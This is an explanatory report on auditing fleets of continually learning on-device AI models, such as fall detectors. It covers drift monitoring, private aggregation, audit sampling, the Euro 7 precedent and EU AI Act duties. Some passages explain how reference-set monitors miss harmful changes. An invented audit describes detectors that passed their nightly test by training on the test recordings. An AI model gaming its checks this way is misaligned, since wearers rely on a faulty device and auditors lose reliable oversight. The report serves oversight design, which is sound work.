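*Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitoring system based on the idea that a single phone's warning is unreliable, but when many phones give warnings under similar conditions, the shared condition may be the cause. The system monitors image classifiers that the maker trains entirely in the cloud and then installs on phones.

Each time the classifier labels a picture, the phone checks the probability of the most likely label. If it is below 0.9, the phone marks the picture as possible drift. It then sends a log entry to the cloud with the result, the time, the device's identity, its location and the version of the model. By default it also uploads 1% of the pictures, which the maker uses to adapt the model.

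The phone's check needs no correct labels, so users don't have to do anything, but it makes many mistakes. When half of the test pictures were distorted, its F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms, peaked at 0.73 out of 1. A statistical test on batches of more than four pictures did slightly better. Hao and colleagues still chose the simpler check because a phone may take a long time to collect a batch.

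A program in the cloud then searches the log for conditions that often accompany a warning. In one small example, the log has five entries from phones in New York and Helsinki. Both entries from snowy weather carry a warning, and so does one of the three from clear days, which is a false alarm. Warnings are three times as common in snow as on clear days. The program would also find that "snow in New York" goes with warnings, but it merges this into the broader cause, snow. It then sets aside the entries that snow explains and checks the rest for other causes.

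When Nazar finds a cause, it makes a separate version of the model for that cause, and each phone chooses the version that matches its conditions. In a test on clear pictures and 16 kinds of distortion, the separate versions were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for one version adapted to everything and 38.7% for the original model. The test assumed that Nazar had identified every cause correctly.

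Hao and colleagues also ran the whole system on street scenes from 50 European cities, adding artificial rain, snow and fog based on historical weather records. Nazar's accuracy was 10.1 to 19.4% higher than that of a single continuously adapted model. Finding the causes took 46 seconds on average, and the full process took 49.5 minutes, mostly for adapting the models. These results come from tests on emulated phones, reported in the 2023 preprint. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) later published *Nazar* at ASPLOS, a conference on computer systems.

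For an auditor, the most useful part of Nazar is its combination of a lightweight check on each phone with a search across the fleet. The same kind of search could show that most of a night's alarms came from fall detectors with one version of the runtime, but it can find only causes that the log records. Hao and colleagues give the example of a faulty lens from one manufacturer. If the log doesn't include the lens, the search might point to a phone model or a location instead.

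The check itself is less suitable for devices that learn, because it relies on the model's own confidence. A fall detector that has trained only on walking and sitting could become very confident that every movement is harmless, and the check would then find no problem. Nazar is meant to stop issuing warnings after an adaptation, so that it doesn't keep reacting to the same cause. An auditor needs a standard that stays fixed while the model changes, such as the audited outputs in a reference set.

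One of their experiments also shows how much adapting a model to one condition can reduce its accuracy in another. A version adapted to fog was right on 66.7% of foggy pictures but only 26.8% of clear ones, while a version adapted to clear pictures was right on 74.6% of the clear ones. A phone that used the fog version on a sunny day would be much less accurate than the result in fog suggested.

If Nazar ran on fall detectors, its log would also be very revealing. It would record where each wearer was throughout the day, and the device would transmit data on 1% of their movements. Hao and colleagues leave better privacy protection to future work.

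### Adding up results without seeing them

Auditors often need only the number of failing devices, not the individual results. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that give a server the sum of many devices' values and no other information about them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a version in which each pair of devices shares a secret random number, called a mask. One device adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the masked values.

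Suppose Anna's fall detector has failed its test, so its value is 1, while Ben's and Carla's have passed, so their values are 0. The masks are 40 for Anna and Ben, 75 for Anna and Carla, and 12 for Ben and Carla. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 100, so 116 becomes 16 and −28 becomes 72.

| Detector | Value | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 1 | + 40 + 75 | 16 |
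| Ben's | 0 | − 40 + 12 | 72 |
| Carla's | 0 | − 75 − 12 | 13 |

The three messages add up to 101, which leaves 1, so the server can count one failed detector. Each message looks like a random number, and the server can't identify whose detector failed.

If Carla's detector went offline before sending its message, the other two would add up to 88, a meaningless number because her masks would not have cancelled. The protocol handles this with secret sharing, in which each device splits its secrets into encrypted pieces and distributes them among the others, so that the remaining devices can help recover the correct sum. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) attributes dropouts to unreliable connections and limited battery life, and *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) puts the dropout rate in practice at 6 to 10%. At that rate, a night's total for the fall-detector fleet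 could be missing 6,000 to 10,000 results, and the missing detectors might fail more often than the rest.

Addition is easy for this kind of cryptography. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains that general multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate almost anything from their private data, scales very poorly as the number of parties grows. But according to *Distributed HDMM* (2025), recent secure-aggregation protocols can handle thousands or even millions of participants, and some tolerate participants who break the rules.

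A sum can still provide the detail an auditor needs. Each detector could send a list of 40 numbers, two for each of the 20 configurations. It would put a 1 in the first position for its own configuration to show that it had replied, and a 1 in the second if it had failed. The server would learn from the sum how many detectors in each configuration had replied and how many had failed, so a fault concentrated in one configuration would be visible.

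However, exact totals can still reveal information about individuals. If the server learned that 12 detectors had failed in a care home, and that 11 had failed when it repeated the count without Anna's, it would know that Anna's detector had failed. Secure aggregation protects individual messages, but it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing totals.

### Randomised answers

Another approach is for each device to make its own answer unreliable before sending it. In a simple form of randomised response, a detector reports its true result with probability 3/4 and the opposite result with probability 1/4. If a share p of the fleet has failed, the expected share of "fail" reports is:

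r = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

The auditor can reverse this to estimate p as 2r − ½. If 25.5% of the detectors report a failure, the estimate is 1%.

A single report then reveals little about the wearer's device, even to an insurer who obtains it. If 1% of the fleet has failed, a detector that reports a failure has only a 3% chance of having failed, because most such reports come from working detectors that gave the false answer.

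Differential privacy defines this protection precisely. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data makes no possible output more than e^ε times as likely as before. A failed detector is three times as likely to report "fail" as a good one, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Randomised response is a form of local differential privacy, in which the device adds the noise itself, so its owner doesn't need to trust the server. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports that Google, Apple and Microsoft have used local differential privacy to collect usage data.

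The noise makes small failure rates impossible to measure. With 100,000 detectors and a true rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimate is:

2 × √(0.255 × 0.745 / 100,000) = 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points

The estimate would usually fall between about 0.5% and 1.5%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the standard error would be nearly three times the rate, and the estimate would be negative more than a third of the time. The auditor would need about 3 million detectors to distinguish 0.1% from zero with reasonable confidence.

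At a 1% failure rate, an auditor would learn about as much about the overall rate by persuading 1,300 randomly chosen wearers to share their true results as by collecting 100,000 randomised reports. In the smallest configuration, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, so the auditor would notice if half of the detectors had failed but not if 1% had.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) explains that noise added on each device makes the final results less useful than noise added after aggregation. Noise added after aggregation distorts the total much less because, with the same ε of 1.1, the auditor needs to add noise of only about 1.3 devices, whatever the size of the fleet.

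| Method | What the auditor's server receives | Typical error in the number of failed detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports | Every detector's result | None |
| Secure aggregation | The exact total | None |
| Secure aggregation with noise on the total | A slightly altered total | About 1.3 |
| Randomised response | Every detector's randomised answer | About 280 |

These figures assume that every detector replies. With noise added to the total, an auditor could easily see that 100 detectors, or 0.1% of the fleet, had failed. But someone has to add the noise before anyone sees the exact total. The system in *Toward provably private analytics* processes the data on the server in trusted execution environments, so outsiders can check what happens to the data. Alternatively, each device could add a small part of the noise before masking its value, so that the noise is large enough to protect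 everyone only once the values are summed.

Some systems already collect data privately from large fleets of devices. The same paper gives the Android keyboard, Apple Photos and Google Health Studies as examples. These systems improve products or gather statistics, but none of them audits models that learn separately.

### The cost of reporting every night

Repeated reports gradually undo the protection. If a detector draws a new random answer every night, a failed one will report a failure on about 22 nights out of 30 and a working one on about 8. Anyone who sees a month of reports can tell with little doubt whether the detector has failed. The values of ε for separate reports add up, so 30 reports have a combined ε of about 33, which gives hardly any protection.

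Designers therefore set a privacy budget. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a reporting system for AI on local devices that tracks this budget and blocks any report that would exceed it. The system never records the text of questions or answers, and it sends randomised reports only in batches of at least 1,000. A fall detector producing one test result a night would take nearly three years to fill a batch on its own.

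If the privacy losses from each report are simply added together and the total privacy budget is 11, a detector could send ten randomised reports before reaching the limit. It could send one every night for ten nights, or one every five weeks for almost a year. Frequent monitoring therefore conflicts with strong privacy, and the auditor may have to save most of the reports for the weeks after a software update.

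Adding noise to the answers also doesn't hide who sent them or when. *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme* (2025) combines randomised data with a simplified design based on Oblivious HTTP, a protocol in which a relay hides the sender's network address from the server that reads the message.

With all of these methods, the device can still use its own result. A detector that fails can alert its wearer at once without notifying anyone else. The auditor may learn that 1,000 detectors have failed without knowing which ones to examine, and would need the wearers' consent to find out.

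### What a fixed reference set misses

A monitor, like the nightly test in the change plan, misses situations that the recordings leave out. Nagaraj therefore recommends choosing inputs that cover the main ways real inputs vary, with extra examples of high-risk situations. For fall detectors, this might mean recordings from people of different heights and speeds, plus more falls on stairs, where injuries are likely to be worse.

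The total divergence can hide a serious change even when the set of recordings is well chosen. Suppose a new adapter lowers the probability for five falls on stairs from 90% to 20% and leaves the other 195 recordings unchanged. The detector would miss all five, and the total divergence would be 5.7. Another adapter that lowers the probability for all 200 recordings from 90% to 80% would cause no misses, but its total would be 7.3. With a threshold of 6, the monitor would flag the harmless adapter and accept the harmful one. It could prevent this by also recording the largest divergence for any single input.

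Lycklama and colleagues point out that checks defined in advance cover only problems that people already know about, and argue that audits after something has gone wrong are also essential. If a detector missed a fall in a care home, for instance, the auditor could add a recording of a similar fall to the reference set, run the stored audited copy on it, and send the recording and the output to the fleet. The new nightly totals would not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, so the monitor would have to keep the old and new recordings separate.

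A reference set also can't show that a wearer has started to move differently. If someone begins to use a walking frame, the recordings stay the same, so an unchanged detector would produce the same outputs as before. A check on live data, such as Nazar's, might pick up a drop in the detector's confidence. The two kinds of check detect different problems, and a device with enough power could run both.

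### What a monitor costs a small device

For a fall detector, nearly all of the overhead comes from the one-minute nightly run through the reference set. The audited outputs take up 800 bytes if each of the 200 probabilities needs 4 bytes, and CUSUM stores only one number. A larger reference set would cover more situations but take longer to run, and Nagaraj leaves that trade-off to the designers.

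Nazar's check adds almost no computation on the phone, because it uses probabilities the classifier already calculates. Hao and colleagues ruled out methods that need a second model, because some phones have too little computing power. They also ruled out methods that send calculations backwards through the network, as training does, because some compressed models can't do this.

A language model needs far more storage. At each position in an answer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a reference set of 200 answers of 100 tokens each, the audited version's probabilities would take up 12 gigabytes. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to about 3 megabytes, but the monitor would then miss changes among unlikely tokens, such as a harmful word that had become ten times as likely but was still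 rare.

At ten seconds per answer, the full test would also take 33 minutes a night. A phone could run 20 of the 200 comparisons each night and finish the set in ten days, but some changes would then go unnoticed for that long. Dividing the set among phones of the same configuration would be faster, but it would reliably reveal only the faults the phones share. Each phone's adapter is different, so a fault in one adapter would show up only if that phone happened to run the comparisons that expose it.

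## Combining the mechanisms in one audit programme

A local monitor can check all 100,000 fall detectors every night, but only on recordings chosen in advance. An inspector with direct access to a detector can examine it much more thoroughly, but inspecting all of them would cost far too much. The table shows what each mechanism misses and how the others can help.

| Mechanism | What it leaves uncovered | What can cover the gap |
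|---|---|---|
| Permitted-change rules | Changes outside the plan that nobody notices, and harmful changes that the plan allows | Local monitors report breaches, and random tests show whether permitted changes do harm |
| Sampling | Devices outside the sample, and changes after the test | Local monitors run on every device between rounds of testing |
| Attestation | Approved software that behaves badly | Random tests measure behaviour, and inspections look for the cause |
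| Local monitoring | Very small changes, situations missing from the reference set, and faults in the monitor itself | Attestation identifies the monitor's code, random tests use other recordings, and inspectors examine the model directly |
| Inspection | Nearly all of the fleet, because each inspection is expensive | Monitors and random tests show which devices most need inspecting |

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, make a similar case for combining audits inside the companies that build the most capable models. They judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and those about a company's governance slowest. Combining several kinds of audit costs the most, but a weakness in one layer can show up in another. These are the researchers' ratings, not measurements, and they concern companies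 rather than fleets of devices.

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different failures. Suppose the nightly monitor misses 30% of failing detectors and a remote test misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 6% of failing detectors escape both. If the remote test misses only detectors that the monitor also misses, 20% escape both, and the monitor adds nothing. The remote test should therefore use recordings that are not in the monitor's reference set.

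### The adaptive loop

An auditor can combine the mechanisms in a loop that spends little on most devices and more on the puzzling ones:

1. Every device sends a cheap signal, such as an attested result from its nightly test. The auditor sorts the fleet into devices that report no problem, devices that report a warning and devices that send nothing.
2. The auditor draws devices at random from each group and gives them a full remote test with new recordings.
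3. The auditor compares the test results with the signals. If they disagree more often in one configuration or among one kind of user, the auditor tests more devices there.
4. The auditor inspects devices whose results still have no explanation. The maker then uses the findings to correct the monitor, the reference set or the change plan.

A detector's signals can disagree with its test results in two ways. If it sends a warning but passes the test, the monitor may be too sensitive, which wastes money. If it reports no problem but fails the test, its wearer is relying on a faulty device that nobody planned to examine, so most of the extra tests should go to this kind of disagreement.

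Some patterns in the results will be due to chance. An auditor who notices several failures in one configuration should use an e-process to test whether the pattern holds on other devices from that configuration, because the original results suggested it.

### Why devices without warnings need random tests

An auditor who tests only the devices that send warnings, perhaps because the budget is small, would learn how many warnings were false but not how many failing devices had sent none.

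*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses the same problem in companies that develop AI products. A team scores each proposed change offline, for example by having a language model judge the product's answers. It releases changes with high scores and drops those with low scores. It runs an A/B test on the rest, comparing the old and new versions on randomly chosen users.

Once the team follows this rule, it no longer measures how the high-scoring changes affect users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining A/B tests cannot show whether these changes are good for users, because the same test data would be consistent with all of them being good or with none being good. The remedy is to also run A/B tests on a random share of the high-scoring changes, called the audit rate.

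Schultzberg simulated a team that considered 150 changes in each period and meant to keep the share of bad releases below 10%. A release was bad if it did not make users better off. From the seventh period on, changes with very high offline scores produced worse results for users. Without audits, the team kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them were bad.

A drift monitor that watched only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. Most of the affected changes had high scores, so few of them reached those tests. With an audit rate of 40%, the same kind of monitor, applied to the audited changes, detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods. The number of bad releases after the problem began fell from 59 to 23 per run.

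In a fleet, the detectors that report no problem are like the high-scoring changes, because nobody would otherwise check them. The simulation concerned product changes, so its detection rates do not carry over to devices. An audit rate of 40% would mean testing about 40,000 detectors, but the speed of detection depends on the number of tests rather than the share. In the simulation, 27 audited changes (about eight in each of 3.5 periods) were often enough because nearly a third of releases were bad. The sample-size formula shows that rarer failures require hundreds of tests, but not tens of thousands. Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate as an open question.

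### Changes too small for a monitor to detect

A monitor's resolution is the smallest change it can distinguish from ordinary noise, such as rounding differences between chips. Nagaraj proves that at any resolution, some changes to a model's weights remain undetectable. A model's outputs change gradually as its weights change, so a small enough weight change in any direction shifts the outputs on the reference set by less than the monitor's threshold. Better resolution shrinks the range of undetectable changes but cannot eliminate it. The proof does not establish how large the range is.

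Nagaraj illustrated this with the simulated 24-weight classifier. The monitor's threshold was a KL divergence of 0.001. In each of 20 different directions, a change of size 0.01 stayed below the threshold and a change of size 0.05 exceeded it.

One tiny change rarely matters, but many can add up. Comparing current outputs on the reference recordings with the audited ones will eventually reveal a steady drift, but by then behaviour in other situations may have changed much more. The fall detector's 200 recordings produce 200 probabilities, far too few to determine an adapter with, say, 10,000 weights. Nagaraj makes a similar argument about large models but presents it as intuition rather than proof.

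Nagaraj therefore recommends pairing continuous monitoring with periodic inspections, in which an auditor examines the current model directly. The monitor records when the model changed and by how much, which makes each inspection more efficient.

### How often to inspect

The time between inspections follows from a short calculation. Suppose undetected change accumulates by at most r per day. After T days it is at most r × T. If the auditor can tolerate a total of e, then r × T must be no more than e, so:

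T ≤ e / r

With a tolerance of 0.1 and a rate of 0.002 a day, the longest acceptable interval is 0.1 / 0.002, or 50 days. At twice the rate, it would be 25 days.

Both inputs are hard to determine. The monitor cannot measure the rate of hidden change, so the auditor has to assume a rate or estimate it from earlier inspections. Nagaraj measures both inputs as distances between weights. These distances are a poor guide to behaviour, so a tolerance of 0.1 might be too strict for one detector and too lax for another.

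The formula also assumes that all the hidden change goes in the same direction. If each day's change went in a random direction, the distance would grow roughly with the square root of time, and reaching 0.1 would take about 2,500 days instead of 50. The formula therefore gives a conservative interval if the assumed rate is right, but underestimating the rate could still make the interval too long.

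Nagaraj considers a single model, but inspecting each of 100,000 detectors every 50 days would take 2,000 inspections a day. An auditor of a fleet can instead inspect a new random sample every 50 days, but this no longer limits undetected change on every device. If ten randomly chosen detectors all pass inspection, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the fleet have a fault an inspection would find.

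### One quarter of the fall-detector programme

The following example covers 13 weeks, and all its results and costs are invented. The wearers have agreed to let the auditor see which detectors send warnings. The auditor has chosen an interval of 50 days, so random tests and inspections take place in weeks 1 and 8.

In week 1, 91,000 detectors report no problem, 1,000 send a warning and 8,000 send nothing. A warning can mean that a detector has rejected several new adapters in a row, or that its software is not on the approved list. The auditor tests a random sample from each group, using recordings from a secret pool:

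| Signal from the device | Devices in the fleet | Devices tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 91,000 | 300 | 6 |
| Warning | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Nothing | 8,000 | 80 of 100 contacted | 4 |

The six failures among detectors that reported no problem matter most. All six belong to one configuration, which has 9,100 such detectors, 30 of which were among the 300 tested. In week 3 the auditor tests another 100 of these 9,100, and 21 fail. This suggests that about 1,900 people with this configuration have a faulty detector that reports no problem.

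The auditor can now estimate how many detectors are failing. If 60% of the detectors with warnings fail, that is 600. If 5% of the silent ones fail, that is another 400, assuming that the 20 owners who did not respond have detectors like the rest. Adding the 1,900 gives a total of about 2,900. An auditor who had tested only the detectors with warnings would have found about 600 of them.

In week 4 the auditor inspects ten of the detectors that had failed despite reporting no problem. Their software had stored the 200 reference recordings in the same folder as recordings of the wearer's own movements. The detectors had trained on the reference recordings every night and learned to recognise them, so they passed the nightly test but missed other falls. Attestation had raised no alarm because the devices were running exactly the software the auditor had approved.

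The auditor uses device logs to explain most of the other failures, then inspects the ten detectors whose failures remain unexplained. Seven belong to wheelchair users, whose movements the maker had never included in its tests. The maker adds recordings of wheelchair users to the reference set and corrects the training program. The correction falls outside the permitted changes, so the auditor tests the new version before its release in week 7.

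In week 8 the auditor draws new random samples from all three groups. None of the 300 sampled detectors that report no problem fails this time. The auditor also tests 100 more detectors with the repaired configuration, and all of them pass. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the detectors with that configuration still fail.

| Activity | Number in the quarter | Invented cost of each | Total |
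|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly signals | Up to 1,300,000 | €0.01 | €13,000 |
| Random tests of detectors that send signals | 800 | €20 | €16,000 |
| Attempts to test silent detectors | 200 | €50 | €10,000 |
| Extra tests in the faulty configuration | 200 | €20 | €4,000 |
| Inspections, half of them on randomly chosen detectors | 40 | €500 | €20,000 |
| Total | | | €63,000 |

The programme costs 63 cents per detector. At the same prices, testing every detector once would cost €2 million and inspecting every one would cost €50 million. The 300 tests that exposed the hidden fault cost €6,000, so cutting them would have saved less than a tenth of the budget.

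### A precedent in vehicle emissions

EU rules on car emissions combine similar mechanisms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), the current framework, known as Euro 7, requires a maker to obtain approval for each type of vehicle before selling it, which corresponds to a central audit. Authorities can then check cars already on the road, a process called in-service conformity. The regulation also calls for tests in real driving conditions to check that cars limit their emissions outside the laboratory.

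Other provisions cover the engine's software and calibration (its settings). The European Parliament and Council prohibit any design or strategy that makes a car appear to comply during a test when it does not comply in ordinary driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1707* (2025) requires makers to document why their cars contain no such design or strategy, and authorities to apply set tests.

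Some changes in an engine's behaviour are legitimate. The European Commission distinguishes a base emission strategy from auxiliary strategies, which replace or modify it only under particular conditions. The car records how much of each trip it drove while a monitored auxiliary strategy was active. In the same way, a fall detector could record how often it used a permitted exception, such as running at lower precision when its battery is nearly empty.

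Euro 7 also requires cars to have an on-board monitoring system, as the European Parliament explains in its summary of the regulation. After each trip, the system calculates the nitrogen oxides emitted per kilometre, using sensors, a model or both. It can then set its status to one of three values:

- "Normal" means that the emission controls seem to work and the system is confident in its measurements.
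- "Intermediate" means that the system cannot reach a conclusion or that its measurements may be less certain.
- "Error" means that it has found a fault or tampering that justifies a repair. As a design target, this status should appear when emissions would be at least 2.5 times the limit.

The cars transmit data from randomly selected trips. Each car calculates a hash of its trip data, which can determine whether the trip is selected. The maker anonymises the data and passes them on, and authorities use them to support their in-service checks. Fall detectors could select themselves for testing in a similar way, using a new random number from the auditor in each round. Only the selected detectors would have to identify themselves.

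Market surveillance authorities must also verify, separately from the in-service exhaust tests, that cars' monitoring systems comply with the rules. They may use cars with an "Error" status for this. Such cars cannot take part in the exhaust tests, because the European Commission regards them as already in the process of repair. The exhaust tests therefore cover only cars whose monitors have not reported an error, much as random tests cover detectors that report no problem.

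The on-board monitoring part of this precedent has no track record yet. A draft act from the European Commission gives 29 November 2027 as the date when Euro 7 starts to apply to all new cars and vans. It applies to new types 12 months earlier, in November 2026, based on the timetable given by IAAF, a trade body. Cars already have diagnostic systems, but the European Parliament and Council concluded that these do not detect faults accurately or quickly enough.

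The comparison between cars and learning devices fails in several ways. Engine software does not retrain itself every night. Cars of the same type may differ because of wear, maintenance or tampering, but they start with the same design, so tests of a few cars provide good evidence about the others.

A car can also measure the outcome that matters, because an exhaust sensor can detect nitrogen oxides whatever the engine software does. A fall detector has no such sensor for missed falls. If it could detect that it had missed one, it could have raised the alarm. Its monitor therefore has to rely on recordings.

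The timetable would also be too slow. Makers have until the end of June to submit the data they received in the previous calendar year, so a record from January could be almost 18 months old when it reaches the authorities. The authorities can request data on particular groups of vehicles sooner, but a fleet that must be inspected every 50 days would need much faster routine reporting.

Finally, if a driver ignores repeated warnings, Euro 7 limits the use of the car until someone repairs it, which protects other people from its exhaust. But a fall detector that switched itself off after a failed test would leave its wearer unprotected, even if it could still have detected most falls.

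## Who can inspect devices and correct them

In the invented audit, about 1,900 people were wearing a faulty detector that reported no problem. Repairing those detectors requires both access to them and the authority to change them, and one party rarely has both when the devices in a fleet keep learning. The maker can send new software but may never have seen the adapters, while each wearer has an adapter but no way to judge it.

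### What each party can see and change

Vadlamani and colleagues list who audits AI systems and how much each can usually see. A company's own staff can examine the model's internals, while outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. Third-party auditors and regulators fall in between. On-device adaptation changes this ranking, because the maker's staff can examine the factory model but not the adapter on a user's wearable device, unless the device uploads it.

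| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The factory model, the training program and whatever the devices report | The software on devices that go online |
| Operating-system vendor | Software versions and crashes | The operating system, and each app's access to sensors and protected hardware |
| Organisation that deploys the devices, such as a care home | Alarms, falls that staff discover, and logs it controls | Who wears a detector, and whether to go on using it |
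| Wearer | Everyday behaviour | Settings, charging, connection and, with enough skill, the software |
| Independent auditor | What the maker and the wearer allow | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | The maker's documents and data, and devices on business premises | Nothing directly, but it can order the maker to act |

The operating-system vendor is easy to overlook. If the detector is an app, a system update that gives apps less time to run overnight could stop both the training and the nightly test, even though neither the maker nor the wearer changed anything.

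Care home staff have evidence that recordings cannot provide. When they find a resident on the floor and no alarm has sounded, they know that the detector missed a real fall, but the maker will not find out unless the staff report it.

### Consent and powers of entry

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets national authorities make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. *Article 74* of the AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, and also lets authorities inspect remotely. An inspector could therefore visit a care home and examine its detectors, although it is less clear whether a resident's own room counts as business premises.

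This power of entry does not cover private homes, so an authority will normally need the owner's consent or a separate legal power, such as a court order, to inspect a detector in one. The authority could buy a detector in a shop instead, but that copy would still be in its factory state, so testing it would not reveal what other copies had learned.

A wearer may consent to a test without consenting to everything an inspector might do. For example, an inspector with direct access might copy the adapter, which could reveal that the wearer's walking has worsened. The wearer should know in advance which files the inspector will copy, who will see the results and whether anyone may alter the detector if it fails.

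EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given and lets people withdraw it, but a care-home resident who depends on the staff may find it hard to refuse. Some people with dementia cannot give valid consent themselves, so an audit that relied on personal consent alone would leave them out, even though many are at high risk of falling.

### Duties after the sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

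The article doesn't specify whether a provider has to measure each copy. A maker of fall detectors might report one miss rate for the whole fleet, which could hide a fault in the smallest configuration. The European Commission could settle the question in its guidance on monitoring plans, which must include a template and be adopted by 2 September 2027.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, the monitoring duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to many products that have their own EU safety laws. The main requirements for those products take effect two years later, so their makers must already monitor compliance with rules that do not yet bind them.

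Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities under *Article 73*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several purposes for this duty, including early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability for providers. Medical devices have separate reporting rules. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, gives makers up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and up to 10 days to report a death. US rules generally give makers 30 days.

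*Article 26* will require the organisation that deploys a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. If the detectors send their logs straight to the maker, a care home may have none to keep.

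Incidents are harder to investigate when a device keeps learning. Suppose a detector misses a fall on Monday afternoon and retrains that night. By Tuesday the adapter it was using during the fall is gone, unless the device saved a copy. A log might show that no alarm sounded, but an investigator would need the old adapter to find out why. The maker could have each device keep its recent adapters and let staff preserve one after an accident.

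### Powers to examine and to order a correction

Article 74 gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets "used for the development" of a high-risk system. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. These powers suit a system that the provider finished before selling it. The movement data that a detector trained on last night may not count as development data, and the provider may never have had it.

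Under *Article 79*, an authority that has enough reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the operator, such as the provider, to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days, or less if a law for that type of product sets a shorter limit. If the operator does too little, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system.

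Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. This could matter for devices that learn, since a maker could follow every rule and still sell a fall detector that becomes dangerous for some wearers. Article 74 replaces these procedures with those in a product's own safety laws if they give equivalent protection. A fall detector sold as a medical device would probably be subject to medical-device procedures.

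An order can also be impossible to carry out in time. In the invented audit, 8,000 detectors sent no signal. The maker could not update them remotely and would have to write to their owners, some of whom it might be unable to identify.

The orders also bind operators, but a private wearer is not an operator. The maker can offer a correction, but the wearer may refuse it. If the maker forced the change overnight, it would be altering a device that someone else owns.

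### What each remedy costs the wearer

Vadlamani and colleagues point out that corrections to a system in use have to be quick, which rules out retraining the whole model. The quickest remedy is to freeze adaptation, which means the device keeps its current adapter and stops learning. This suits a detector that still passes but is getting worse. However, a frozen detector can't adapt to changes in its wearer, so someone who recovers from a hip operation would keep a detector fitted to their limp.

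A rollback replaces the current adapter with an earlier one. The safest choice is often the factory version, because an auditor has tested it thoroughly, but restoring it erases everything the device has learned. Suppose a fall detector raised four false alarms a week when it was new and one a month after six months of training. A bad night's training then makes it miss 30 of the 200 recorded falls. Returning to the factory version would reduce the misses to 12 but bring back the four false alarms a week, and the wearer might stop wearing the device.

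The device can lose less of what it has learned by storing earlier adapters that passed the nightly test. If an adapter takes up 1 megabyte, keeping one for each of the last seven nights and one for each of the last 12 months would take 19 megabytes. If a fault appeared last night, restoring the previous night's adapter would erase only a day of learning.

But a stored adapter is only as reliable as the test it passed. The detectors that had trained on their own test recordings passed every night, so all their stored adapters might have the same fault. An old adapter may also be incompatible with a newer base model. If the device keeps training with the same program on similar movements, it may learn the fault again, so the maker usually has to freeze the device or repair the program as well.

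Quarantine cuts a device off from other devices or from some of its own functions. A home assistant in quarantine might still answer questions but not unlock the front door. Quarantine is most useful when devices share what they learn, as in Node Learning. Suppose one device had a faulty adapter, and every device with the adapter passed it to three new neighbours each night. After three nights, 64 devices would have it, and isolating the first one would achieve little unless the devices had recorded where their adapters came from.

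A recall may be the only remedy if the hardware is faulty or the device never goes online, but it can leave people unprotected. Suppose the maker recalls all 2,000 detectors in the smallest configuration because they miss 21% of falls, and the owners wait five days for replacements. If each wearer falls once a year on average, about 27 falls will go undetected during the wait, whereas the faulty detectors would have missed about six of them.

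The recall is still worthwhile in the long run, because the faulty detectors would miss 420 falls a year, compared with 120 for detectors as good as the audited version. The maker should send the replacements before it asks for the old detectors back. Even then, a replacement would start without the wearer's adapter unless the maker could transfer it safely.

### Who is liable for what a device learns

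*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the example of an insurance agent to show how learning complicates liability. A developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An agent uses the product, which learns from that use and begins to discriminate illegally against clients.

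The agent caused the change unintentionally and probably knows too little about AI to have prevented it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. The software company is also a candidate because it chose to adapt a general model for an industry with particular risks. Wilf-Townsend does not decide between them. He argues that today's AI companies are good targets for regulation because they have both expertise and control, and that learning after release could leave these with different parties.

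Regulating a company's practices instead of its models would not fully solve this problem, because the important changes could happen after the company had finished its work. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might examine individual copies or limit how developers let models change. He stresses that his argument is speculative, since no AI company had released a general-purpose model that learned continually from everyday use.

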